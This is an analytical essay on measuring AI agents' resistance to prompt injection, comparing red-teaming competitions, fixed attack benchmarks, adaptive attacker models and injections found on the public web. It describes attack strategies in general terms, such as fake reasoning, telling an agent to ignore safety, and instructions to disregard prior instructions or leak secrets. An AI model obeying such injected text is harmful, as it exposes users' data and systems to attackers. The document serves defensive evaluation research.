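The average success rate stopped at 80% because some tasks were much harder for attackers than others. Attacks often succeeded on the malicious script task and rarely on the file theft task. Repeating an attack helped a lot if it sometimes worked, but little if it almost never did.

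These results are dated, since the model is two years old and agents have become harder to attack. But the design is still useful because it gives separate figures for changing the attack and for repeating it.

### Whether the attacker needs to be a person

Competitions use human attackers and let them adapt, while fixed benchmarks do neither. If adaptation explains the different results, a good enough program that adapts should do about as well as a person.

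In 2024, people were clearly more successful than automated attacks, at least against chatbots. *HarmBench* is a set of harmful requests used to test whether a chatbot refuses. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people succeeded on more than 70% of these requests against defences with reported attack success rates in the single digits under automated attack. But the people could spread an attack over several messages, while the programs had only one, so the result reflects both the attackers' skill and their freedom to hold a conversation.

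A year later, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Their company, Dreadnode, runs Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking language models, mostly by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who relied on typing attacks by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, while those who used a program at some point solved 69.5%.

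This doesn't show that programs write better attacks, because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Some of that difference comes from how the sessions were classified, since the researchers used the number of requests to help decide which were automated. Their first sorting rule labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual.

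Users also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation is more common on harder challenges. This should make automation look less effective than it is, but users who write scripts are probably more skilled and persistent than average, which should make it look more effective. Only 347 combinations of user and challenge involved any automation, and in more than half of those the user also worked by hand.

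The study also shows how much the success rate depends on what is counted. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

Two studies from July 2026 use current language models as attackers, and they allow closer comparisons.

### An attacker that remembers

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another. In one scenario the target has to keep a password secret, and in another it has to judge a research paper whose authors have slipped a forged reviewer's score into their reply. The targets had no working tools, so the scenarios test only what a model writes, not what an agent does.

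The attacking model has up to 15 rounds. In each, it reads its own earlier texts and the target's responses, then writes a new text. The target has no memory of previous rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini.

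Both counts use the same scenarios and models, but the first-round figures are low partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios so that successful attacks would tend to emerge over several rounds. Later rounds also give the attacker more tries and more information, and the increase reflects both.

A control experiment on three scenarios compared an attacker that could see its previous attempts and the responses with one that couldn't. Both had up to 15 attempts per contest. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 contests, and the one without it won none in up to 540 attempts.

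This small experiment is the most direct evidence that learning from responses matters more than the number of tries. It doesn't show that plain repetition is useless. CAISI repeated attacks that already worked more than half the time, whereas first attempts in Jain and colleagues' scenarios almost never worked.

The target's memory also mattered. In another control experiment, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the target started afresh each round and in 31% when it retained the earlier attempts. When the attacker's instructions were also adapted to an ongoing conversation, the rate was 15%. Competitions normally reset the agent for every attempt, as these scenarios do, so failed attempts don't make later ones harder. Resetting is realistic for emails arriving on different days, but less so for someone arguing with an agent in one long chat.

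Jain and colleagues also asked what several attackers add. Against each target, they compared the best single attacking model with all three together, counting distinct successful texts:

| Target | Best single attacker | All three attackers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 2.2 |

Jain and colleagues note that three attackers also fought three times as many contests as one, so the apparent benefit from variety may come from the extra contests. No two wins used the same text, so the totals of 25, 30 and 53 distinct texts are just the numbers of contests won against each target. These totals would also have risen if the best attacker alone had fought three times as many contests, perhaps by more. A better test of variety would give one attacker the same total budget as the three and count the scenarios broken.

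### Trained attackers on the Arena's scenarios

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections by having it attack other models that were learning to resist it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the model on scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues described. They removed the entrants' attacks, had language models write new ones, and used GPT-5.1 as the target throughout.

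First, GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, wrote one attack per scenario without access to the target. It did about as well as the human entrants on average. It did much better when it could try its attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which had the same access plus the special training, did best. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human entrants in 13%.

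GPT-Red's 84% and the human entrants' 13% probably don't measure the same thing. Entrants in the Arena broke Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate per attempt, in 35% of scored scenarios, so it is unlikely that they broke GPT-5.1 in only 13%. The human figure is more likely an average over many people's attacks, including poor ones, which would fit the paper's description of it as an average success rate. GPT-Red's figure is for the text it selected to submit after private practice on the same target.

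GPT-Red also had information that the entrants lacked. Its testing tool could provide the probability the target assigned to each token and comments from models acting as judges. The scenarios were new to it, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on an internal copy of the Arena.

Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. This limit matters because everyone in the comparison was given the scenario and the harmful goal, and choosing them is a large part of a real attacker's work.

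The comparison within GPT-5.5 is more informative than the one with people because only the attacking model's access to the target changes. In both this comparison and Jain and colleagues' control experiment, feedback from the target makes a large difference.

In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers given the same number of calls to the target. Each tried to make a model break its developer's instructions through text in a lower-priority message. One made independent attempts, and the other revised its text after each response. Both succeeded more often with more calls, but the one that revised did better, and its lead grew as the number of calls increased. Independent attempts helped here, unlike in the smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues.

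An adaptive attacker can still have a low success rate on a fixed set of tasks. With the same scenarios and the same access, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this mostly shows that a model can learn to resist a particular attacker. A new crowd of attackers, or an attack program trained elsewhere, would be a more demanding test.

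The 2026 results suggest that competition entrants' advantage no longer comes from being human, at least once somebody has defined the scenario. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the automated search that did slightly worse than the best individual used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and stronger attacking models now exist. People are still more likely than automated search to come up with kinds of attack that nobody has defined in advance.

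### Why the shares don't add up

Four of these experiments come close to changing one thing at a time:

| Experiment | What changed | Success before | Success after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, held-back Workspace tasks | new attacks in place of old ones | 11% | 81% | 70 |
| CAISI, five injection tasks | 25 attempts in place of one | 57% | 80% | 23 |
| Jain and colleagues, three scenarios | the attacker could see its earlier attempts | 0% | 36% | 36 |
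| Nasr and colleagues, 29 combinations | all entrants in place of the best individual | 75% | 100% | 25 |

The four rises in the last column add up to 154 points, but a success rate can't rise by more than 100. The column therefore doesn't divide the gap into separate parts due to new attacks, retries and the size of the crowd.

The results differ partly because the experiments used different models, tasks and starting success rates. Repetition can add at most 19 percentage points to an attack that succeeds 81% of the time, but up to 90 to one that succeeds 10% of the time.

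Even on a single system, the share due to each cause would depend on the order in which a tester made the changes. Suppose an old attack works on 1% of attempts and a new one on 10%, and that all attempts are independent and equally hard:

| | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 1% | 18% |
| New attack | 10% | 88% |

Going from the old attack with one attempt to the new attack with 20 adds 87 points. Switching to the new attack first adds 9 points, and the extra attempts then add 78. In the other order, the extra attempts add 17 points and the new attack then adds 70. Both breakdowns are correct, because 61 of the 87 points appear only when the new attack is combined with the extra attempts.

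The causes are also hard to change separately. An attacker needs several attempts to learn from responses. Adding people to a competition adds both attempts and ideas, since one person may try something that another never would. The rise from 75% to 100% in Nasr and colleagues' competition includes both, and their figures can't show whether the best individual would have broken the remaining seven or so combinations with more time.

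To separate the causes properly, a tester would need to try every combination of these conditions on the same tasks and the same model: old and new attacks, one attempt and many, with and without feedback, and one attacker and several with the same total number of attempts. CAISI's experiment and the control experiments by Jain and colleagues each cover some of these combinations. Testing the rest with automated attackers would be fairly cheap. The most important missing test is also the simplest, which is to give the old template as many attempts as the adaptive attacker.

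## What happens when competition attacks become a fixed benchmark

Gray Swan has saved successful attacks from its competitions and turned them into fixed benchmarks. Once saved, the attacks no longer change, and developers have time to study them. If competition attacks succeed because they are strong, a saved set should stay difficult for new models, but if they succeed mainly because they are new, the set should become easy once developers have responded.

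### Which attacks the organisers kept

Entrants in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge produced about 62,000 successful attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers rechecked these with a stricter language-model judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario to create the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark of 4,700 attacks. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840, so nearly every combination had five attacks that passed the second check.

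Dziemian and colleagues built a suite from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in a similar way, with a limit of nine. It has 2,679 attacks rather than the roughly 4,600 the limit allowed, because entrants had broken some models only a few times, or never, in a given scenario.

These limits make the suite more balanced than the competition was. Entrants succeeded roughly 1,700 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60 times against Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 28 to 1. The suite has 344 attacks that broke Gemini and 44 that broke Opus, a ratio of 8 to 1. More than half of the suite still comes from successes against five of the easier targets (Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Amazon Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1).

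### Keeping only the successes

Dziemian and colleagues then ran the whole suite once on each of the 13 competition models and on two others. Models that can't process images skipped the 230 attacks from the computer-use scenarios. Success rates were much higher than in the live competition:

| Model | Success per live attempt | Success per saved attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 |
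| Kimi K2 with thinking | 4.8% | 30% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% | 5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 4.2% | 53% | 13 |

A fixed benchmark can show a higher attack success rate than the competition it came from, even though the models are no weaker and attackers can no longer adapt their attacks. The competition's rate counts every attempt, including beginners' guesses, while the benchmark includes only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model.

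The selection also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break in the live competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse on the suite. Gemini's high attack success rate in the competition came largely from the computer-use scenarios, which supplied only 9% of the saved attacks.

The suite also retested each competition model on the attacks that had originally broken it. For Opus 4.5, at least half of those 44 attacks worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the about 67 successful attacks behind its 2.5% rate. Its rate on attacks that had broken only other models was at most about 1.7%. A model released after the competition has an advantage over the models that took part, because the suite contains no attacks chosen for having broken it.

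### Attacks that fail the second time

Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on the same model each attack had originally broken, and many failed. The repeated attacks worked about as often on the Claude and GPT models as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL, so a model that is hard to break isn't necessarily less likely to fail when a successful attack is repeated.

Saved attacks can fail when rerun by chance alone, even if neither the texts nor the model has changed. Suppose entrants write 90 weak texts that each work 10% of the time and ten strong texts that each work 90% of the time. If they try each text once, nine from each group succeed on average, and the organisers save all 18. When the organisers rerun those 18, they can expect about one success from the weak group and eight from the strong group, so half of the saved attacks fail.

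If *p* is a text's chance of working, the live success rate is the average of *p*, and the expected rerun rate is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. The expected rerun rate is never lower than the live rate, because texts with a higher *p* are more likely to be saved, and it is below 100% unless every saved text is certain to work.

Judging errors have a similar effect, since an attack that a judge wrongly accepted will probably fail on a rerun. The stricter judge for the 2025 suite should have removed some of these attacks. Dziemian and colleagues suggest running each attack several times to measure its reliability, but consider this impractical for a competition of the Arena's size.

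### Attacks on strong models work almost everywhere

Attacks differ greatly in how well they transfer, meaning how often they work on a model other than the one they first broke. In the Arena suite, this depended mostly on how hard the original target was:

| Model the attacks had broken | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
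| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

None of the 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked about half the time or more on nearly every other model. Dziemian and colleagues think that the attacks on Opus exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas the attacks on weaker models use simpler tricks that stronger models have learned to resist.

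Part of the difference may come from the scenarios. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, presumably the easier ones, and other models probably fail more often there too. The attacks on Qwen3 VL come from a wider range of scenarios, including ones where nobody broke Opus. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which entrants broke both models. Entrants could also rework an attack that had succeeded on one model and try it on another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated the transfer rates.

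The 2025 competition showed the same pattern. Attacks that had broken Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 transferred best to other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Some attack texts also transferred between scenarios. One template, in which the attacker only had to replace the harmful request, worked in 58% of all scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

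These results suggest that some competition attacks are strong in themselves, since they worked on models they hadn't been written for. The kinds of attack were mostly familiar. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the Arena's attempts into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning that imitates the model's own thoughts had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Entrants had already used it in 2025. The next most successful strategies were telling the agent not to think about safety (4.1%) and promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%), and researchers had discussed both long before.

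The strategies also had similar success rates, with 24 of the 27 between 3.0% and 4.3%, although the average attempt used four strategies at once, which obscures differences between them. Whether an attack worked probably depended more on its wording and its fit with the scenario than on its general type.

### Choosing attacks for a benchmark

The transfer results create a problem for anyone who builds a suite from equal quotas. Only 1.6% of the attacks in the Arena suite come from Opus 4.5. A new model that failed against 60% of those and 1% of the rest would have an overall score of 2.0%, slightly better than Opus 4.5's own, despite being highly vulnerable to the best attacks in the set. Separate scores for attacks from strong and weak models would reveal this vulnerability.

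A benchmark designer could instead keep only the attacks that transfer well. Fewer tests would then be wasted on attacks that a strong model would almost certainly ignore. But such a suite leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness of one model, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most of the 2025 attacks were closely tailored to one model and scenario. The suite would also be poor at ranking weak models, since nearly all of them would fail.

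Secrecy also affects the choice, because a published attack could help criminals and developers could train on it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore released their scenarios and scoring code but kept most of the attacks private, and they run the full suite for other researchers on request. The 95 attacks they published had broken Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model they tested. Because the organisers selected the attacks this way, running the public set on one of those closed models should give an attack success rate close to zero.

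### How the 2025 suite aged

When ART was new, models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with one attack per scenario. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios.

The way ART was built made this result almost certain for models that had taken part in the competition. ART has about 107 attacks per scenario, and up to five of those had already broken the model under test in that same scenario. If each had a 50% chance of working again, all five would fail only 3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini provide better evidence because neither had been in the competition, and the attacks worked well on them too.

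By late 2025, the suite's attacks had become less effective against the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts, while The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for rivals. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's failure rate was 0.1% with one attempt and still close to zero with 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluation.

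These later scores come from a reduced version of ART. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic describes a test with 19 scenarios and a subset of attacks that had worked on several models. The fall from near-certain failure to almost no failures is far too large for the reduced test to explain, but the exact percentages aren't comparable with those from 2025.

The same card calls ART nearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the limit to distinguish between models. A month later, Anthropic announced in the Claude Opus 5 card that it had retired the benchmark. ART was therefore a useful measure of Claude models for little more than a year, though it may still be informative for weaker models.

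### The successor

Anthropic now reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which comes from a further competition in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use. Despite its name, it is separate from the Arena suite of 2,679 attacks. Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes and other developers. Attackers try to cause actions that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

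From the successful attacks, the partners selected 1,130 that transferred well between models. That is about 40 per scenario, too few for 100 different attempts, and the published scores go up to 15:

| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
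| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may include additional safeguards, so any difference should favour its competitors. It left Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of direct comparisons because the attacks came from a competition in which entrants had attacked those two models.

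The failures seem to be concentrated in a few scenarios. If every scenario were equally hard, a 3.1% chance of failing per attempt would give GPT-5.6 Sol a 38% chance of failing within 15 attempts, but its score is 20.0%. For Opus 5, a score of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could come from a single scenario where an attack succeeds within 15 attempts a little over half the time. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may therefore depend on one scenario and shouldn't be given much weight.

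Rankings can also change with the set of attacks. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). That is the reverse of their order on the IPI benchmark. OpenAI's rates are close enough that small changes in the test could reorder them, but the gap between Sol and Luna is much smaller than the twofold difference in Anthropic's table.

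Claude models are already approaching the limit of the new benchmark. Opus 5 was at 2.0% in July, which left little room for improvement, and in the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust so far on the IPI benchmark. The benchmark may therefore become uninformative for Claude models even sooner than ART did.

### Better resistance or familiar attacks

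If attacks in a fixed suite succeed less often over time, models may have become better at resisting injections in general, or developers may have trained them on the saved attacks or very similar ones.

Developers had the opportunity to train on the competition attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner lab the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. Going by the suite's list of sources, that would have given Anthropic up to 48% of the Arena suite and OpenAI up to 46%. Anthropic also helped select the attacks for the IPI benchmark, so it presumably had access to them. Access doesn't prove that either company trained on the attacks, but sharing them was meant to help developers make their models more robust.

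A lower score could reflect a real improvement even if developers trained on the saved attacks. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training on known attacks gave some protection against unseen ones.

One result from the Arena suite suggests that models can improve without training on the saved attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models that hadn't been in the competition, failed against 16% of the attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed against 45%. Google is unlikely to have trained Gemini 3 Pro on the attacks, since Dziemian and colleagues tested it when the suite was new. Some of the difference is because the suite includes 344 attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition. But even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed against 37% of the rest, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate.

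Better evidence comes from putting new attackers in front of the same models. For the Sonnet 5 card, Gray Swan ran a one-week competition with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. Each entrant could submit only one successful attack per model and scenario, which stopped people from piling up successes with small edits to the same text. Several models took both this test and the IPI benchmark, including these three:

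| Model | New attackers, success per attempt | IPI benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 20.8% |

The columns count different things, so only the comparison between models is meaningful. The Claude models' lead did not shrink against new attack texts in new scenarios, although it should have if they did well on the benchmark because they had memorised its attacks. Entrants succeeded 16 times as often against GPT-5.5 as against either Claude model. On the benchmark, GPT-5.5 failed only about four times as often within 15 attempts, and the similar GPT-5.6 Sol failed only about six times as often as Opus 4.8 with a single attempt.

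The improvement from one Claude model to the next also persisted. Sonnet 4.6 failed in 1.41% of attempts, more than seven times the rate for Sonnet 5. In coding scenarios, the rate fell from 3.3% to 0.1%. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the four tool-use scenarios.

Most of the fall in scores for these Claude models therefore probably reflects a real gain in resistance. The competition can't rule out that the models have only become used to Gray Swan's style of scenario, because Gray Swan organised both tests and many of the same people may have taken part. One week is also a short time, and a per-attempt rate doesn't show how many of the 11 scenarios attackers eventually broke.

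Another reason for caution is that a model can score near zero on a saved benchmark and still fail often against an automated attacker. Gray Swan's Shade, a program that learns to attack a set of earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With thinking enabled and no additional safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed in 23 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in seven, although the two models had tied in the competition and scored almost the same on the IPI benchmark. Opus 5, which scored 2.0% on that benchmark, failed in 13. Part of the difference between the Shade and benchmark results comes from Shade's larger number of attempts.

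A new competition could separate the explanations if it used the same models in both old and new scenarios, with the saved attacks run alongside the new ones:

| If the scores fell because | Saved attacks | New attacks, old scenarios | New attacks, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model resists injections in general | rarely work | rarely work | rarely work |
| the model recognises the saved texts | rarely work | often work | often work |
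| the model has learned the old scenarios | rarely work | rarely work | often work |

Here "often" has to mean more often than against a model whose developer never had the saved attacks. Otherwise the effect of fresh attacks would be mixed up with the ordinary advantage attackers get from being able to adapt. Every round should also include an older model, because a lower success rate could be due to harder scenarios or fewer skilled entrants.

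Dziemian and colleagues planned to hold such competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, and Gray Swan's rounds continued until at least August 2026. However, the newest models often aren't included. Mythos 5 wasn't in the one-week competition because Anthropic had withdrawn it after a US export-control directive, and in July 2026 Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent test for Opus 5.

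## Which score says more about attacks on deployed agents

In the Arena, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and entrants eventually broke it in 35% of the scored scenarios. A company choosing a model for an email agent could use either number. Which one matters more depends on who attacks the agent, how many tries they get and what the agent can do once an attack works.

### Three positions

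CAISI favours competitions because entrants, like real attackers, adapt to the target. It also thinks the results can help buyers choose between models. The more capable models in the Arena weren't consistently safer, so buyers can't assume that the most capable model resists attacks best.

Average rates are more useful for judging attacks that have no particular target. Attackers often put injected text on a web page and wait for agents to read it. As Anthropic points out in the Claude Opus 5 card, a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to pick out users or systems. These attackers usually can't see how the agents responded, and they get only one try against most agents. The share of tries that work therefore matters much more than whether a crowd would eventually have got in given three weeks.

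Anthropic's description of its own adaptive tests gives this view some support. Attackers in those tests work directly on the test scenarios and get many attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target is set up and each attempt makes detection more likely.

The third position is that neither score is enough. Both usually describe a model, but the harm comes from the whole system, including its tools, permissions and filters. An agent that can only read and summarise public pages might mislead its user, but it can't transfer money. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. This advice applies whether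 the model fails once in 200 attempts or once in 20,000.

The first two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about attackers who choose a specific target and the other is about attackers who don't. The risk from each kind of attacker needs to be calculated separately.

### Mass attacks

For untargeted attacks, the expected number of compromised agents per day is:

agents × inputs per agent × share of inputs with an injection × success per attempt

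Suppose a million agents each read 1,000 emails, pages and files a day. One in 10,000 of these inputs contains an injection, and 0.5% of injections work. These numbers are invented. Each day, the agents would read a billion inputs containing 100,000 injections, and 500 of those injections would succeed.

An individual user would encounter an injection every ten days, and one would succeed about every five and a half years. That rate looks negligible to the user, but it can be a serious problem for the company that runs the agents, which would have 500 compromises to deal with every day.

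The formula doesn't include scenario coverage. It uses the success rate of the attack texts that deployed agents actually encounter, and a per-attempt rate from a benchmark or competition can't simply be substituted for that. The Arena's entrants had inside knowledge of each scenario, and AgentDojo's usual score comes from one old template, so either rate could be much too high or much too low.

The average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across texts. Many agents run on the same model, and many read copies of the same text. A rate of 0.5% could mean that every text works once in 200 tries, or that one text in 200 works every time. In the second case, a single text causes all 500 compromises, and the operator can prevent more by blocking it. But if someone copies that text onto another thousand pages first, the number of compromises jumps while the model's benchmark score stays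 the same.

### A determined attacker

An attacker who wants a particular company's files can try more than once, so the useful number is the chance of at least one success in a set number of attempts. The retry formula gives this chance if nobody interferes, but the operator may notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out. The chance that an attempt fails without ending the attack is *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Within *k* attempts, the attacker succeeds with probability:

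*p* × (1 − *r*^*k*) / (1 − *r*)

When *d* is zero, this is the ordinary retry formula. The table gives the result for up to 200 attempts by two hypothetical attackers. One sends texts that each have a 0.5% chance of working, and the other has already found a text that works half the time.

| Chance of being shut out after each failure | Texts with a 0.5% chance | A text that works half the time |
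|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 32% | 99% |
| 5% | 9% | 95% |
| 20% | 2% | 83% |

Even weak detection works well against the first attacker but has little effect on the second, who rarely needs more than two or three tries.

The second attacker is plausible. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, at least half worked again. An attacker can search for such a text in private, on a rented copy of the same model, where the victim can't see the failed attempts. The text may then fail on the real agent, which has different standing instructions, tools and filters. The attacker's success therefore depends heavily on how closely they can copy the target, which neither per-attempt rates nor coverage measures.

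Limited feedback also slows attackers, but it doesn't necessarily stop them. Ma and colleagues' attack program improved its texts using only how often each had worked, though mostly against an old, weak model.

Once a text works, the attacker can also reuse it on everyone else who runs the same agent, which combines the two risks. If somebody developed a text that worked 50% of the time and spread it as widely as the injections in the mass-attack example, it would cause 50,000 compromises a day instead of 500, until operators found and blocked it. Operators couldn't foresee this from the average rate for ordinary web text, but they might from a competition.

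### Injections on the public web

Some public web pages already contain prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as ones that tell a model to disregard its instructions. They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about injection. They found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000.

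They found more through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Here is what the injections were for. Some have more than one aim:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
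| Expose a visitor as an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Change the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's instructions | 13 |

Few of these resemble the attacks in AgentDojo or the Arena. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away from their content. Comments and other posts by ordinary users accounted for 1.8%, even though an attacker who doesn't own the site would have to use that route, which is the one WASP tests. Apart from the 13 attempts at theft, the most dangerous were probably the 157 injections meant to make an agent run commands, some of them destructive.

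Most of these texts also had no effect. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed ones. Among the four formats, plain text had the highest rate, 3.9%, probably because stripping out the page's code also removes the signs that the injection was hidden from human readers.

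Success rates in the other formats were low partly because some runs ended in errors. When the models received a page's full HTML code, 20% of runs failed this way because the page was too long for the model. The models also had no tools, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

Few of the people who placed these injections seem to have adapted them to a target. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, which suggests that most people copy a text and leave it there. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. The check looked for any known injection phrase on the old page, not for the same text, so some people may have revised the wording during that year.

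However, the search method is biased towards this conclusion because it finds familiar English phrases and misses the disguised ones a careful attacker would write. It also can't cover private email and documents, or pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds. They also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

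With those limits in mind, their figures can replace some of the invented ones. If a million agents each read 1,000 random pages a day, together they would encounter about 8,000 pages containing an injection. About 50 of those injections would work each day at the success rate for closed models. Only about one injection in 1,200 was designed to extract secrets. If those worked as often as the rest, one would succeed every three or four weeks across all million agents.

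This estimate is very rough because agents don't pick pages at random, the rate for closed models is based on five successes, and about half of the injections are in technical headers that many agents never receive. But counting only theft, the estimate is at least a thousand times smaller than 500 compromises a day. For mass attacks, how common injections are and what they are written to make agents do can matter more than any difference between models' scores.

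### What happens when someone rewrites these texts

The web study supports the second position, as long as attackers don't improve. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if attackers do improve. The work comes mainly from Perplexity, which offers an AI browser agent. From September 2025 to September 2026, the researchers collected pages that a deployed agent had visited and that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Language models then voted on which pages contained an injection. After further checks, the researchers built a benchmark from 32,187 injections found on live websites and 6,488 from an earlier benchmark. They left each injection unchanged and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

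The researchers sampled 1,024 tasks and tried each one on seven models in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated files, messages and private data. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, one language model analyzed the agent's run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. They repeated this for up to 64 attempts.

| Model | Original text | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change something |
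|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The first column is in the same low range as Khodayari and colleagues' results, although the texts, models and tasks were different. The second column is evidence for CAISI's view that a fixed set of attacks, even real ones, understates what an adaptive attacker can do.

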